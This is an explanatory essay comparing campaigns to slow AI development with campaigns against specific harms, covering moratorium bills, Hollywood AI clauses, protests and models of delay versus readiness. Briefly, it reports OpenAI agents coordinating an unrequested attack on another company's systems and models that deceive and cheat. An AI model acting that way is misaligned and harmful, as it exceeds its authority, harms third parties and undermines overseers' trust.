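# Slowing AI Development as the Goal of Opposition Movements, Compared with Campaigns Against Particular Outcomes

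## What opponents of AI ask for

Opponents of artificial intelligence (AI) agree on little else. They include nurses, novelists, parents, rural homeowners, computer scientists, socialists and at least one former Tea Party leader. They have considerable public sympathy. In an NBC survey, 46% of Americans had a negative impression of AI and 26% a positive one, according to *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI. But the opponents have no agreed demand. Some want the companies that build AI to slow down or stop, while others do not object to the pace and want a law or a contract that prevents a particular harm.

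Much of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do that work. Their critics worry about what the models already do and about superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual tasks.

### Two strategies

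Deceleration means making it the goal to slow, pause or stop AI development. Outcome-based advocacy means campaigning against specific results of AI, with a separate remedy for each, without asking for AI development to slow overall.

People have campaigned against job losses from AI both by trying to slow the technology and by trying to prevent the losses directly. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York took the first approach in March 2026, when they proposed halting construction of new data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run their models. Sanders's office described the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The halt would last until national safeguards existed, and according to Converge Digest's *Sanders, AOC Introduce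 Bill Seeking Moratorium on AI Data Centers*, those safeguards would have to protect workers from losing their livelihoods to AI.

Hollywood's writers sought specific rules to protect their own work from AI. After their 2023 strike, they won a contract that bars studios from using generative AI to replace writers or making them rewrite an AI-generated script, a job that usually pays less than writing an original one. Writers may still use AI if the company agrees. Actors, who also went on strike that year, won control over digital replicas of themselves and the right to be paid for them.

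The writers' clauses apply for as long as their contract lasts, however good the models become, but they cover one trade and do not slow AI development. A moratorium would give more time to bookkeepers and call-centre workers, who have no such contract. Their protection after it ended would depend entirely on what Congress had written in the meantime. The two strategies are easy to combine, as in the bill, whose pause ends when a list of outcome-based demands has become law.

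### What "slowing AI" can mean

Until recently even people who feared AI seldom proposed slowing it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that those most worried about human extinction had dismissed the idea for years while taking on the far more ambitious job of designing a safe superintelligence. Katja Grace used "slowing down dangerous AI" for any of these:

- less progress in general, as would happen if funding for AI declined;
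- a shift of effort away from work that leads more directly to risky outcomes, as would happen if people and money moved from very large models to other projects;
- a halt to some categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe, which could mean a permanent end to systems that are dangerous by nature.

Someone can want one of these and reject the rest. A researcher may want staff to move from making models more capable to making them controllable, and still think a general fall in AI funding would be wasteful. Grace's list is also broader than deceleration as defined above, because she deliberately included safety rules that cause delay as a side effect. A law that requires a safety test before release will delay a company by some weeks, but its backers are not seeking delay if they would be just as happy with a test that took an afternoon. A halt until researchers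 can show that a system is safe is a less clear case. It counts as deceleration because its backers want the work to stop, though they want this in order to achieve a particular outcome.

Hardly anyone in the debate values slowness for its own sake, so a useful question is what one would do with the extra time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a company many campaigners want to slow, asked it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that period were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous ones. By September 2026 he supported a slower pace, though not a halt. He thinks an extra year or two spent studying models that can now deceive and cheat could greatly reduce the risk.

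Others would use the time differently, so the length of the slowdown they want also differs, possibly by decades. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI*, addressed to effective altruists (a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk) and safety researchers, argues for a slowdown lasting decades. That would give people who understand the danger time to reach positions of power, and humanity time to improve its ethics before it builds something that will act on them. Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, wants a treaty that stays in force until people know how to keep AI under control, however long that takes.

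They may also disagree about when to start. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in favour of being able to "pace the frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking the US government to help build the tools for a later slowdown. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

People who want a permanent ban come closest to treating slower AI development as a goal in itself. But even they mainly want to prevent superintelligence, and would let the rest of computing continue.

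### Who the opponents are

Campaigners on extinction risk fear that superintelligent AI will escape human control and kill everyone. PauseAI lobbies for an international treaty to halt the development of large models until meaningful safety rules are in place. *Anti-AI Explained* (Rumage, 2025) reports that another group, Stop AI, considers a pause too weak and wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. These campaigners are the purest decelerationists, and most of them are alarmed solely by the speed of technical progress.

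Labour and creative workers are more likely to see AI as the latest round of automation and workplace surveillance. They bargain over its use, and artists, authors and record labels have sued over the copying of their work. More than 200 musicians went further and called on technology companies to stop developing music generators that could replace them. But labour has no single aim. Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter Blood in the Machine, told Understanding AI that the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, would probably have no clear answer if asked what AI policy should achieve. Unions' interests also conflict, because construction workers build the data centres that many white-collar workers oppose. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) described this split.

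Child-safety groups worry that chatbots show teenagers unsuitable material and damage their mental health. Their cause has supporters in both major American parties. The attorneys general of 44 states endorsed a 2024 bill to create a commission on preventing the use of AI to exploit children, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has called child safety the most immediate issue. Child safety is the clearest example of a campaign against a particular outcome, because a company can change what its chatbot discusses with teenagers without slowing work on its next model.

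Data-centre opponents want to keep a particular building out of a particular place. They object to its water use (much exaggerated, according to Understanding AI), its effect on electricity bills, its noise and the loss of countryside. Party matters less on this issue than on almost any other in American politics. In survey data cited by Spotlight PA (2026), 53% of conservative Republicans opposed data centres in their area, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans, which puts the conservatives closer to the Democrats than the moderates are.

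It is uncertain how far these local fights are about AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treated them as a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life, but two marches that PauseAI organised in Britain, a week apart in November 2026, point the other way. The Edinburgh march drew an estimated 6,000 people, most of them from groups fighting data centres planned near their homes. The London march drew 300, and there was no wave of new planning applications there. *Marching Against AI Data Centres* (Allan, 2026), an account by a Scottish Labour Party member, described the call to stop superintelligence as "muted at best" in Edinburgh. Two marches cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that a planning application mobilises far more people than AI in general does.

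Left-wing populists object above all to who controls AI. Sanders speaks of "Big Tech oligarchs", and in September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went well beyond the data-centre bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, announced legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator has set safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. But opposing the companies does not always mean wanting to slow AI down. The British group Pull the Plug, despite its name, says in its *About Us*, "We are not against tech, nor are we anti-AI". It wants citizens' assemblies with binding powers over AI, which could in principle vote for faster development.

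Right-wing populists also dislike Silicon Valley, and much of their fight is within Donald Trump's coalition, where nationalists such as Steve Bannon oppose technology libertarians such as Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen. The populists talk about jobs, children, electricity bills and the power of states to make their own rules. They had an early success in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill, as Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* recounted. The camps opposing AI are also connected. The Miami Herald reported that Humans First, a conservative group led by the former Tea Party leader Amy Kremer, began as an offshoot of the Center for AI Safety, which has past ties to effective altruism.

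### What they think AI is

A disagreement about the technology itself underlies the differences over policy. Much of the intellectual left holds that a language model only predicts the next word. The novelist and critic Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call it a con. On this view, a campaign to stop superintelligence is counterproductive because it repeats the companies' advertising. The extinction-risk campaigners think nearly the opposite. Sanders and most of the American right at least take the technology seriously, as Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argued.

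The view that AI is just autocomplete has become very hard to defend. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents coordinated and attacked another company's systems, which nobody had asked them to do. Amodei cited that incident and AI's growing role in building its own successors as his two reasons for wanting a slower pace.

Many outcome-based demands make sense whichever side is right about how capable AI will become. Even if Bender and Hanna are right that AI will make jobs worse without being able to do them, a writer replaced by a bad machine loses as much income as she would to a good one, and the 2023 contract protects her either way. The case for deceleration depends much more on AI's future capabilities. If the models were about to stall anyway, a treaty to hold them back would be wasted effort. This is part of why Merchant found Sanders's warnings about human survival "alienating" to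 some on the labour left.

A loose slogan can briefly unite people who want AI development slowed with people who oppose particular outcomes. On 20 October 2026 the new organisation Irreplaceable held a walkout under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including the nurses' union, the consumer group Public Citizen, the environmental group Food & Water Watch and the extinction-risk campaigners of Stop the AI Race. The stated concerns were careers, backyards, privacy and lives. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that about two dozen people, some with signs about water, gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office to demand a pause so that the public and Congress could set limits. Although the protesters demanded a slowdown, most of the grievances behind that demand were about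 particular outcomes.

### What frontier development needs

A company needs a very large number of specialised chips to build a frontier model, and data centres with land, electricity and cooling to house them. It also needs the money to pay for all this long before the model earns any, and researchers who know how to turn the computing power into a better model. Every way of slowing development makes one of these scarcer, more expensive or illegal to use.

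A construction moratorium restricts data centres, and export controls restrict the supply of chips. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would add some export controls by restricting sales of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections. Protesters outside a laboratory are often trying to reach its researchers. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the San Francisco march of March 2026, for example, said his main audience was Anthropic's employees. The bill to ban superintelligence would also affect researchers, since violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Outcome-based rules affect frontier development mainly by reducing companies' income. A contract clause or lawsuit that ends a profitable use leaves the company with a little less to spend on its next model.

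Opponents have focused unevenly on these inputs. Data centres, which are large, local and ugly, attract most of the anger, while the factories that make their servers and electrical equipment face almost none. Researchers may become a less useful point of pressure as AI takes over more of their work.

### Dates

- December 2022: Grace publishes the case for considering a slowdown.
- 2023: thousands of researchers and technology executives sign an open letter for a pause; Hollywood's writers and actors win their AI clauses.
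- 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the actors' union had endorsed.
- July 2025: the US Senate votes 99 to 1 to leave states free to regulate AI.
- September 2025: Trazzi and Denys Sheremet hold a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office.
- 28 February 2026: PauseAI and Pull the Plug march together in London.
- 21 March 2026: Stop the AI Race marches in San Francisco.
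- 25 March 2026: Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announce their data-centre moratorium bill.
- July 2026: 1,224 employees of frontier companies ask for the means to slow down later.
- By mid-August 2026: New York becomes the first state to impose a data-centre moratorium, as Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported.
- 3 September 2026: Sanders and Casar propose to ban superintelligence, on the day OpenAI releases its Astra model.
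- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for a slower pace.
- 20 October 2026: activists in 50 American cities and campuses join the "Freeze AI Now" walkout.
- 14 November 2026: an estimated 6,000 people march against data centres in Edinburgh.
- 5 December 2026: the date of Pull the Plug's London march for regulation, for which its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists copyright theft, misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage as grievances.

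## The arguments for making delay the goal

People who want to slow AI development give two different reasons. Those who fear dangerous AI want time to make it safe, while a strand of the political left wants time for workers to organise. Both groups can support the same moratorium, but they would use the time differently and need different things slowed down.

### Time for safeguards

The safety argument for delay is that safeguards take time to develop. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, made the argument at length in a March 2026 essay. He calls deliberately holding back AI's capabilities "capability restraint". Carlsmith argues that at each stage of development, people have to learn how to make the next generation of systems safe before they build it. If they run out of time at a stage where the systems are dangerous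 enough, he argues, humanity permanently loses control. He hopes that AI will do much of the safety research, but the amount of time it has would still matter.

Anyone who admits that superintelligence might overpower humanity, but rules out slowing down even where nothing else would work, has in effect accepted that everybody dies in those cases. Carlsmith thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this point. Someone who denies that superintelligence could ever overpower humanity can consistently reject the conclusion.

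A fast pace also leaves less time to deal with other harms. Carlsmith mentions biological weapons, mass unemployment and AI-assisted dictatorship, and guesses that counting such risks generally strengthens the case for restraint. Addressing each harm separately requires different experts, bills and campaigns, whereas a slower pace would allow more time to deal with all of them. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, drew a similar lesson from social media. She said in the institute's *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing* that regulators find it nearly impossible to catch up once harmful business models are entrenched.

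However, Kak was defending the right of American states to pass AI laws, and states can act early without slowing development. A state could have regulated social media in 2008 without a pause in software engineering. Pace is a shared cause of these harms only to the extent that somebody is trying to keep up with them. A company that sells a manipulative chatbot to 13-year-olds, for example, does the same damage whether its next model arrives in six months or three years.

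Delay could also help against harms nobody has listed. An outcome-based campaign has to name a harm before it can demand a remedy, and someone listing harms in 2023 could easily have left out anything like the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A slower pace gives people more time to notice such harms and respond.

The people who impose a delay also don't need to understand AI very well. Grace made this point in reply to the worry that ignorant politicians would regulate badly. Ignorant rules slow things down all the time, usually by accident, and stopping a car from running takes far less knowledge than making it run well. This is a good reply if delay is all one wants, but blunt rules can do great harm, as one of Grace's own examples shows. Her list of valuable technologies that societies have held back includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that by her account was killing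 500,000 people a year while American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. Regulators can certainly hold a technology back for decades, but it is much less certain that they would hold back the right parts of AI.

Grace thinks that even a year or two of delay would be very valuable. Each extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of that time has to go toward something useful. Governments change, which may make an agreement between rivals possible. Public opinion can also turn within weeks, as it did in February 2020, so a movement that wins one year of delay has a fair chance of winning another.

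The open letter to effective altruists that asks for decades of delay sets a stricter standard for preparation, under which humanity would be unready even if engineers had solved every technical problem. In its thought experiment, Columbus offers Ferdinand and Isabella plans in 1492 for a superintelligence that would perfectly follow its makers' values. A modern reader placed on the Spanish throne would confiscate the plans, because those values allowed the expulsion of the Jews and the persecution of heretics. Our descendants may think just as badly of our values, for instance because of how we treat farmed animals.

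### A model of readiness

A simple model helps show how much a delay is worth. Suppose preparation has a constant chance of succeeding, at a rate of r per year. Success might mean that researchers find a reliable way to control the next systems, or that legislators pass an adequate law. If dangerous systems arrive after T years, the chance that the world is still unprepared is e^(−rT).

As an illustration, suppose preparation is completed at a constant rate of r = 0.2 per year, so that it takes five years on average. If the systems also arrive in five years, the chance of being unprepared is e^(−1), or 37%. If a slowdown delays them by three years, to year eight, that chance falls by nearly half, to e^(−1.6), or 20%.

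If the same slowdown also makes preparation slower, cutting r to 0.125, then rT is 0.125 × 8 = 1, as it was before the delay, and the chance of being unprepared is again 37%. Delay helps only if preparation does not slow in proportion. Here the time available grows by 60%, so preparation has to keep more than five-eighths of its old speed.

| Rate of preparation (r) | Average time needed | Unprepared after 5 years | After 8 years | After 30 years |
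|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 0.7% | 0.03% | almost 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 37% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 0.125 | 8 years | 54% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 90% | 85% | 55% |

Whether preparation would keep its pace if AI development slowed depends on the kind of preparation. Legislators can write a liability law, and a government can train inspectors, without access to a more powerful model. Technical safety research depends more on new models, because researchers learn a lot from the systems they are trying to make safe. Grace lists the objection that this research may be most productive just before dangerous AI arrives, in which case it would be better to delay AI later. She finds this plausible but unproven.

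The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the objection further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that safety research makes moderate progress until the first system capable of general human-level work exists, then very rapid progress for some weeks or months because researchers can study the system itself. Progress stays fast for about another year and later becomes very slow. If that is right, a year of delay is worth much more just after such a system exists than before it. His advice is therefore to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach that point quickly and then slow down.

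The design of a slowdown also affects r. Carlsmith points out that a halt to all AI work would stop much of the research it was meant to allow time for, so he wants rules that let safety researchers keep working with real models. A company that drops out of the race could even speed up preparation by moving more of its staff and computers to safety research.

The model also explains why people who agree about the danger want such different delays. According to Carlsmith, anyone who would leave the hard version of the safety problem to human researchers, who are few and slow, probably needs a very long delay. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would use the time to produce people more intelligent than anyone now alive and let them solve the problem. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade. The kind of moral progress needed in the 1492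 story may take even longer. If its rate is 0.02, a delay from year five to year eight changes very little, so someone who expects such slow progress is right to find a three-year pause nearly pointless.

At the other extreme, a problem that takes a year to solve will almost certainly be solved within five years even without a delay. A short delay therefore helps most when preparation is neither very fast nor very slow. Bostrom finds the same pattern in a much more elaborate model, where very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch.

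The readiness model is clearly too simple in treating preparation as something people finish once, since each more capable generation of AI may raise the problem again. Carlsmith therefore prefers standing rules, which let developers take the next step only after meeting a safety standard, to one long pause followed by a return to the old race.

### What waiting costs

The arguments so far have not counted any harm from delay. Bostrom argues that delay does great harm, because a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure diseases and perhaps ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only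 choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would lengthen the average life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom's answer is less startling when he includes the option of waiting while safety improves. The best delay is then at most a few years for most of the risks and rates of progress he considers.

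Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are already alive. Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to leave future generations out of a decision that could prevent them from existing. He also thinks Bostrom's figure for the yearly risk of death, 2.5%, is much too high, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. For civilisation as a whole, he assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, a further year of delay would be worthwhile to someone who cares mainly about civilisation's survival if it cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points, and to someone who cares about the people now living if it cut that risk by about 1 point. Carlsmith thinks a slowdown could easily reduce the risk by that much each year for some years, though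 perhaps not for decades.

His figures can be put into the readiness model. With r at 0.2, moving from year five to year eight lowers the chance of being unprepared by about 17 points. Waiting those three years adds 2.25 points of risk for each person alive, or 0.3 points for civilisation. The delay is therefore justified for people alive today if being unprepared carries more than about a 14% chance of catastrophe, and for civilisation if it carries more than about 2%. At 1%, it is not justified on either count. Carlsmith criticises campaigners who talk as if a slowdown were worthwhile at 1% whatever the rate of safety progress, or who would continue it until someone had all but proved that AI was safe. If the slowdown cut r to 0.125, no level of danger would justify it.

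These calculations assume that a slowdown can happen. They leave out races between countries and the possibility that unused chips, money and ideas could build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ended.

### Time to organise

The political argument does not depend on superintelligence. Gavin Mueller, a lecturer in digital culture at the University of Amsterdam, made it in *Decelerate Now* (2020), two years before ChatGPT appeared. He wanted the left to adopt a "decelerationist politics", which would slow technological change and limit companies' power while workers built their organisations.

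Workers have power over an employer when they can act together. They need time to get to know one another, recognise a shared grievance and trust that their colleagues will walk out too. Meanwhile, employers keep replacing stable jobs with gig work, passing tasks to software and bringing in new systems to measure and schedule everyone. Mueller thinks this constant reorganisation scarcely leaves workers time to recover, let alone fight back. If it slowed down, they could organise. He also worries that billionaires spend some of the profits on political causes that weaken workers further.

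Mueller values delay because it changes who holds power. He could not call a pause a success, as Carlsmith could, if it made AI safer but left Amazon with just as much power over its warehouse staff.

Mueller takes his example from the Luddites, English weavers of the early nineteenth century who smashed the machines that were turning their skilled, well-paid trade into cheap piecework for children. The Luddites were expert users of machinery and opposed only what they called "Machinery hurtful to Commonality", which he takes to mean machinery that destroyed the independence of whole communities so that factory owners could profit. He concludes that technology is not neutral, because a new machine often strengthens one side in a dispute over work. He also thinks the attacks helped create the movement, because the weavers discovered who their allies were by wrecking stocking frames at night.

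The argument would be circular without that last claim, because workers who are too weak to resist a new scheduling system are hardly strong enough to slow down an industry. Mueller has to argue that small acts of obstruction build the strength for larger ones.

A recent alliance gives this argument some support. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) joined the nurses' union in backing the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium, and hoped to build momentum across industries. As evidence of growing resistance, it cited local communities that had blocked data centres, and faculty unions that had blocked contracts with AI vendors and written protections into their own agreements. But the faculty unions won those protections without a slowdown in AI development, because they were already organised. Their experience suggests that organising leads to restraints on AI at least as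 much as the reverse.

The Luddites are also an awkward precedent because they lost. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the factories kept spreading. Mueller admires the solidarity the Luddites built, but it didn't restore the weavers' old wages.

Other advocates of delay avoid the name "Luddite". Grace says that refusing an AI likely to destroy the world is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. In February 2026, Sanders recalled in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that people first saw his proposal as a "radical, fringe and Luddite idea". If Mueller's history is right, though, the original Luddites were about as selective as Grace in which technologies they opposed.

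Mueller cites a Pew poll in which 85% of Americans favoured restricting automation to the most dangerous forms of work, and concludes that almost everyone wants to decelerate, as he does. He reads too much into the poll, because a limit on how machines are used would still let engineers improve them as fast as before. His examples of Luddite policy include a British proposal for a robot tax and a French law that bans free delivery of discounted books. The French law, at least, targets a particular outcome, the protection of bookshops.

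### What degrowth writers add

Mueller hoped that the new Luddites would join forces with the degrowth movement, which rejects endless economic growth as a route to a better life. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) have since applied post-growth economics to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. Post-growth economics is a broader school that includes degrowth, and its supporters want rich countries to stop pursuing GDP growth.

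The main addition O'Neill and colleagues make is the idea of "enough". Carlsmith would let development continue once the next step was safe, but they want some limits that do not depend on safety research. When companies use energy more efficiently, they often produce more, so total consumption rises anyway. O'Neill and colleagues therefore propose hard caps on data centres' electricity use or on computing power itself. They prefer AI tools controlled by people over agents that act on their own. They also want communities to decide democratically how much is enough, which they call "collective self-limitation".

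An energy cap would limit the amount of AI more reliably than its capabilities. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, models could keep improving under a fixed cap. Timing is also a problem. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that AI's capabilities double about every seven months, but their remedies include new forms of ownership for the big AI companies and an economy with a different purpose. Those changes would take longer than seven months, and probably longer than seven years. If anything, this is a reason to slow AI first and reform the economy afterwards.

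### A moratorium as leverage

Some socialists treat delay as a bargaining chip. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight*, from April 2026, presented a moratorium on data centres as a means to democratic control of AI, and as the only leverage its supporters have. The article was also enthusiastic about the people the demand brought together, including teenagers in DeKalb County, Georgia, and conservative farmers in Howell Township, Michigan.

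Delay can give opponents bargaining power, as a strike does for workers. A company that has ordered its chips and promised its investors a data centre loses money every month it cannot build, so a town or state that can hold up the project can ask for something in return for letting it go ahead.

For this to work, opponents must be able to stop construction. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The company must also be unable to build elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved just across the state line, where it affected the air and water of the same people. Such moves are one reason to want a national moratorium.

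The opponents must also be willing to settle. Residents who would reject a data centre on any terms give the company no reason to offer them anything. And they need to know what terms they would accept, just as strikers need to agree on a wage demand before they can judge an offer. On this point the leverage argument conflicts with Mueller's view that a movement can do without a plan. Sanders's first call for a moratorium, in December 2025, was meant to give "democracy a chance to catch up" (quoted in The Nation, 2026). No company could have met that as a condition, but the bill that followed in March listed specific terms.

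People who want delay for the sake of safety have another reason to be wary of bargaining. A county might give up its moratorium in exchange for lower electricity bills and some union construction jobs. That could be an excellent deal for the county, but it would not make the models trained there easier to control.

### Who gains from delay

Mueller assumes that a slower pace helps the weak, but Bostrom concludes the opposite. He argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose if superintelligence goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, so other things being equal they should want it sooner than the young and comfortable do. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would mean launching superintelligence even earlier.

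This depends on whether the benefits would reach them. Mueller expects unchecked technology to lead to authoritarianism, with the very rich retreating to bunkers and private islands. O'Neill and colleagues point out that markets distribute goods according to people's ability to pay. If only the rich could afford the new medicine, the poor would share the risk from AI without getting the treatment. Not all older people reason as Bostrom suggests, either. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances, partly because he thinks the race may kill him before he is 65.

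A delay could also protect the companies that are already ahead. A halt to new data centres would make the existing ones more valuable, and the largest technology firms own many of them. If a pause stopped everyone from building more capable models, OpenAI and Anthropic could go on selling the ones they have and save the cost of developing successors, while a start-up would lose its chance to overtake them. But the leading companies have spent enormous sums expecting growth, and a long halt might ruin one of them. It is hard to say in general which effect would be larger.

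The history of safety policy gives some reason for suspicion. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that official interest in extinction risk ended up strengthening governments' ties to the industry. Most of the resulting measures were voluntary, and companies such as Scale AI helped the British and American safety institutes set their standards. A halt would be much stricter than those standards, but if it included licences and exemptions, the same companies would have plenty to lobby about.

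Carlsmith worries about a different concentration of power. Governments might enforce restraint between countries by merging AI development into a single project, or by relying on one dominant state to police the others. He is less concerned about regulation within a country. The American aviation regulator, for example, certifies aircraft without building any, and the manufacturers still compete.

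Who benefits also depends on what slows down. Carlsmith's argument requires slower development at the frontier, while Mueller's requires slower adoption in offices and warehouses. A frontier pause would leave employers free to install existing models, and the reorganisation Mueller complains about could go on for years. A strong union contract would do little to stop a laboratory from training a dangerous system that it used only internally. A moratorium on data centres affects both development and adoption a little, which may be part of why people with different aims can agree on it.

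### Postponing the question of what to want

Mueller says that a movement needs "no preconstructed plan". He thinks that even successful revolutions are haphazard. Here he follows the French philosopher Louis Althusser, who explained the Russian Revolution as the merging of many currents, some hostile to one another. He also quotes an 1881 letter in which Marx warned that detailed programmes for the future distract people from the present struggle.

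Kak is more worried about this. Speaking about the coalition that defeated the ban on state AI laws in 2025, she said, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," and that the harder question was what the opponents do want. Her remarks were published by the AI Now Institute. Republicans and Democrats could unite against the ban without agreeing on what any state law should contain, because its defeat left each state free to decide for itself. The critic Evgeny Morozov made a similar complaint in a Boston Review forum, *The AI We Deserve*. He distinguished "realists" from "refuseniks" and thought there had been little effort to work out what a real alternative to today's AI would be.

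Mueller may well be right about winning support. Most Democrats who were asked about Sanders's moratorium in late 2025 rejected it. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026, candidates across the political spectrum were calling for state-level pauses on data centres. People could support a pause out of concern for their water, bills or jobs without agreeing on which mattered most.

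A movement can sometimes succeed without proposing an alternative. An article in Prospect magazine describes a dispute among architects about designing facilities for executions and solitary confinement. Some thought humane architects should accept the work because less humane ones would otherwise do it. An architect named Sperry argued for refusing it, and that side eventually won on execution and prolonged solitary confinement. Those who refused did not need to propose a better execution chamber, because they did not want one built at all. People who want a permanent ban on superintelligence are in much the same position. Most other opponents do need an alternative, because they would accept some uses of AI on terms that someone has to write.

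Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* urges legislators to "resist the impulse to stop technology". A movement that already knows which rules it wants should be able to explain why it doesn't ask for them now. It can reasonably answer that companies keep building while legislators debate, and may have no reason to compromise until something stops them. The AI Now Institute, for example, wants a time-limited moratorium and has published state and local policies to go with it.

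A movement that does not know what it wants risks the moratorium ending before it finds out. Under the readiness model, if opponents of AI would need five years on average to agree on their terms, there is an 82% chance that they will still have none when a one-year moratorium ends.

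## How campaigns against particular outcomes work

A campaign against a particular outcome has to name a harm, identify who could prevent it, choose a remedy, win it and then enforce it. The campaign can fail at any step. Campaigners may describe a real harm but find nobody to sue or bargain with, or win a rule that nobody checks. Hollywood's unions went through these steps by striking, while state officials worried about chatbots have gone to court and AI safety groups have gone to state legislatures.

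### The Hollywood contracts

Screenwriters feared that studios would have software write a first draft and then pay a human less to fix it. They knew who could prevent this, because the big studios already negotiated as a group with the Writers Guild of America (WGA). The guild's strike began in May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) reported that the studios thought it was too early to make rules about AI and preferred to wait until 2026.

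The guild chose a remedy that removed much of what studios could save by using AI. AI-generated text does not count as "literary material" under the contract, according to WGA's *Know Your Rights*. A studio may give a writer an AI-generated screenplay, but it must disclose that AI produced it and treat the writer as the first writer, so it cannot pay only a rewrite fee. It also cannot require a writer to use AI. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI models on writers' scripts, but the guild reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids it.

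The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days and won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. According to the union's *Digital Replicas 101*, a producer must give a reasonably specific description of the intended use and get the actor's consent for each project. The actor signs the consent clause separately, so a studio can't hide it in the standard terms. If the replica appears in the film it was made for, the producer usually has to estimate how many days the actor would have worked and pay for those days. Producers also can't use a background actor's replica to avoid hiring that actor.

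The 2023 rules were much weaker on "synthetic performers", characters that look human but copy no recognisable person. Producers only had to notify the union and bargain with it.

These clauses are fairly easy to enforce. An actor knows whether she signed a consent form, and her union can take the producer to arbitration if she didn't. A writer can't tell as easily whether a draft came from a chatbot, so the writers needed a disclosure requirement.

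### How the clauses have held up

Both unions kept their AI protections when they negotiated new contracts in 2026, but the writers gained little. According to WGA's summary of the deal, companies must now notify the guild when they license scripts for training a commercial AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss payment. *Hollywood's AI war cools off* (Snow, 2026) reported that the guild had wanted the studios to pay for training but dropped that demand. The guild's health fund was a more urgent problem because it was about $200 million short.

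The actors used the 2026 talks to close gaps in their earlier contract. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes several:

- Producers can now make a replica from ordinary footage without scanning the actor. The new contract makes clear that such replicas get the same protection as scanned ones.
- Producers could alter a performance without fresh consent if they kept to what was "scripted". Only a script that the actor had received by the last day of shooting the scene now counts.
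- Producers could use a replica to dub an actor into another language without asking. They will need consent for films and programmes that start shooting from July 2027.
- Producers may not use a replica during a strike if the actor could have refused the work.

The last of these may matter most in the long run, because without it a studio with a library of replicas could keep filming when actors refuse to work, which is how they won their AI rules.

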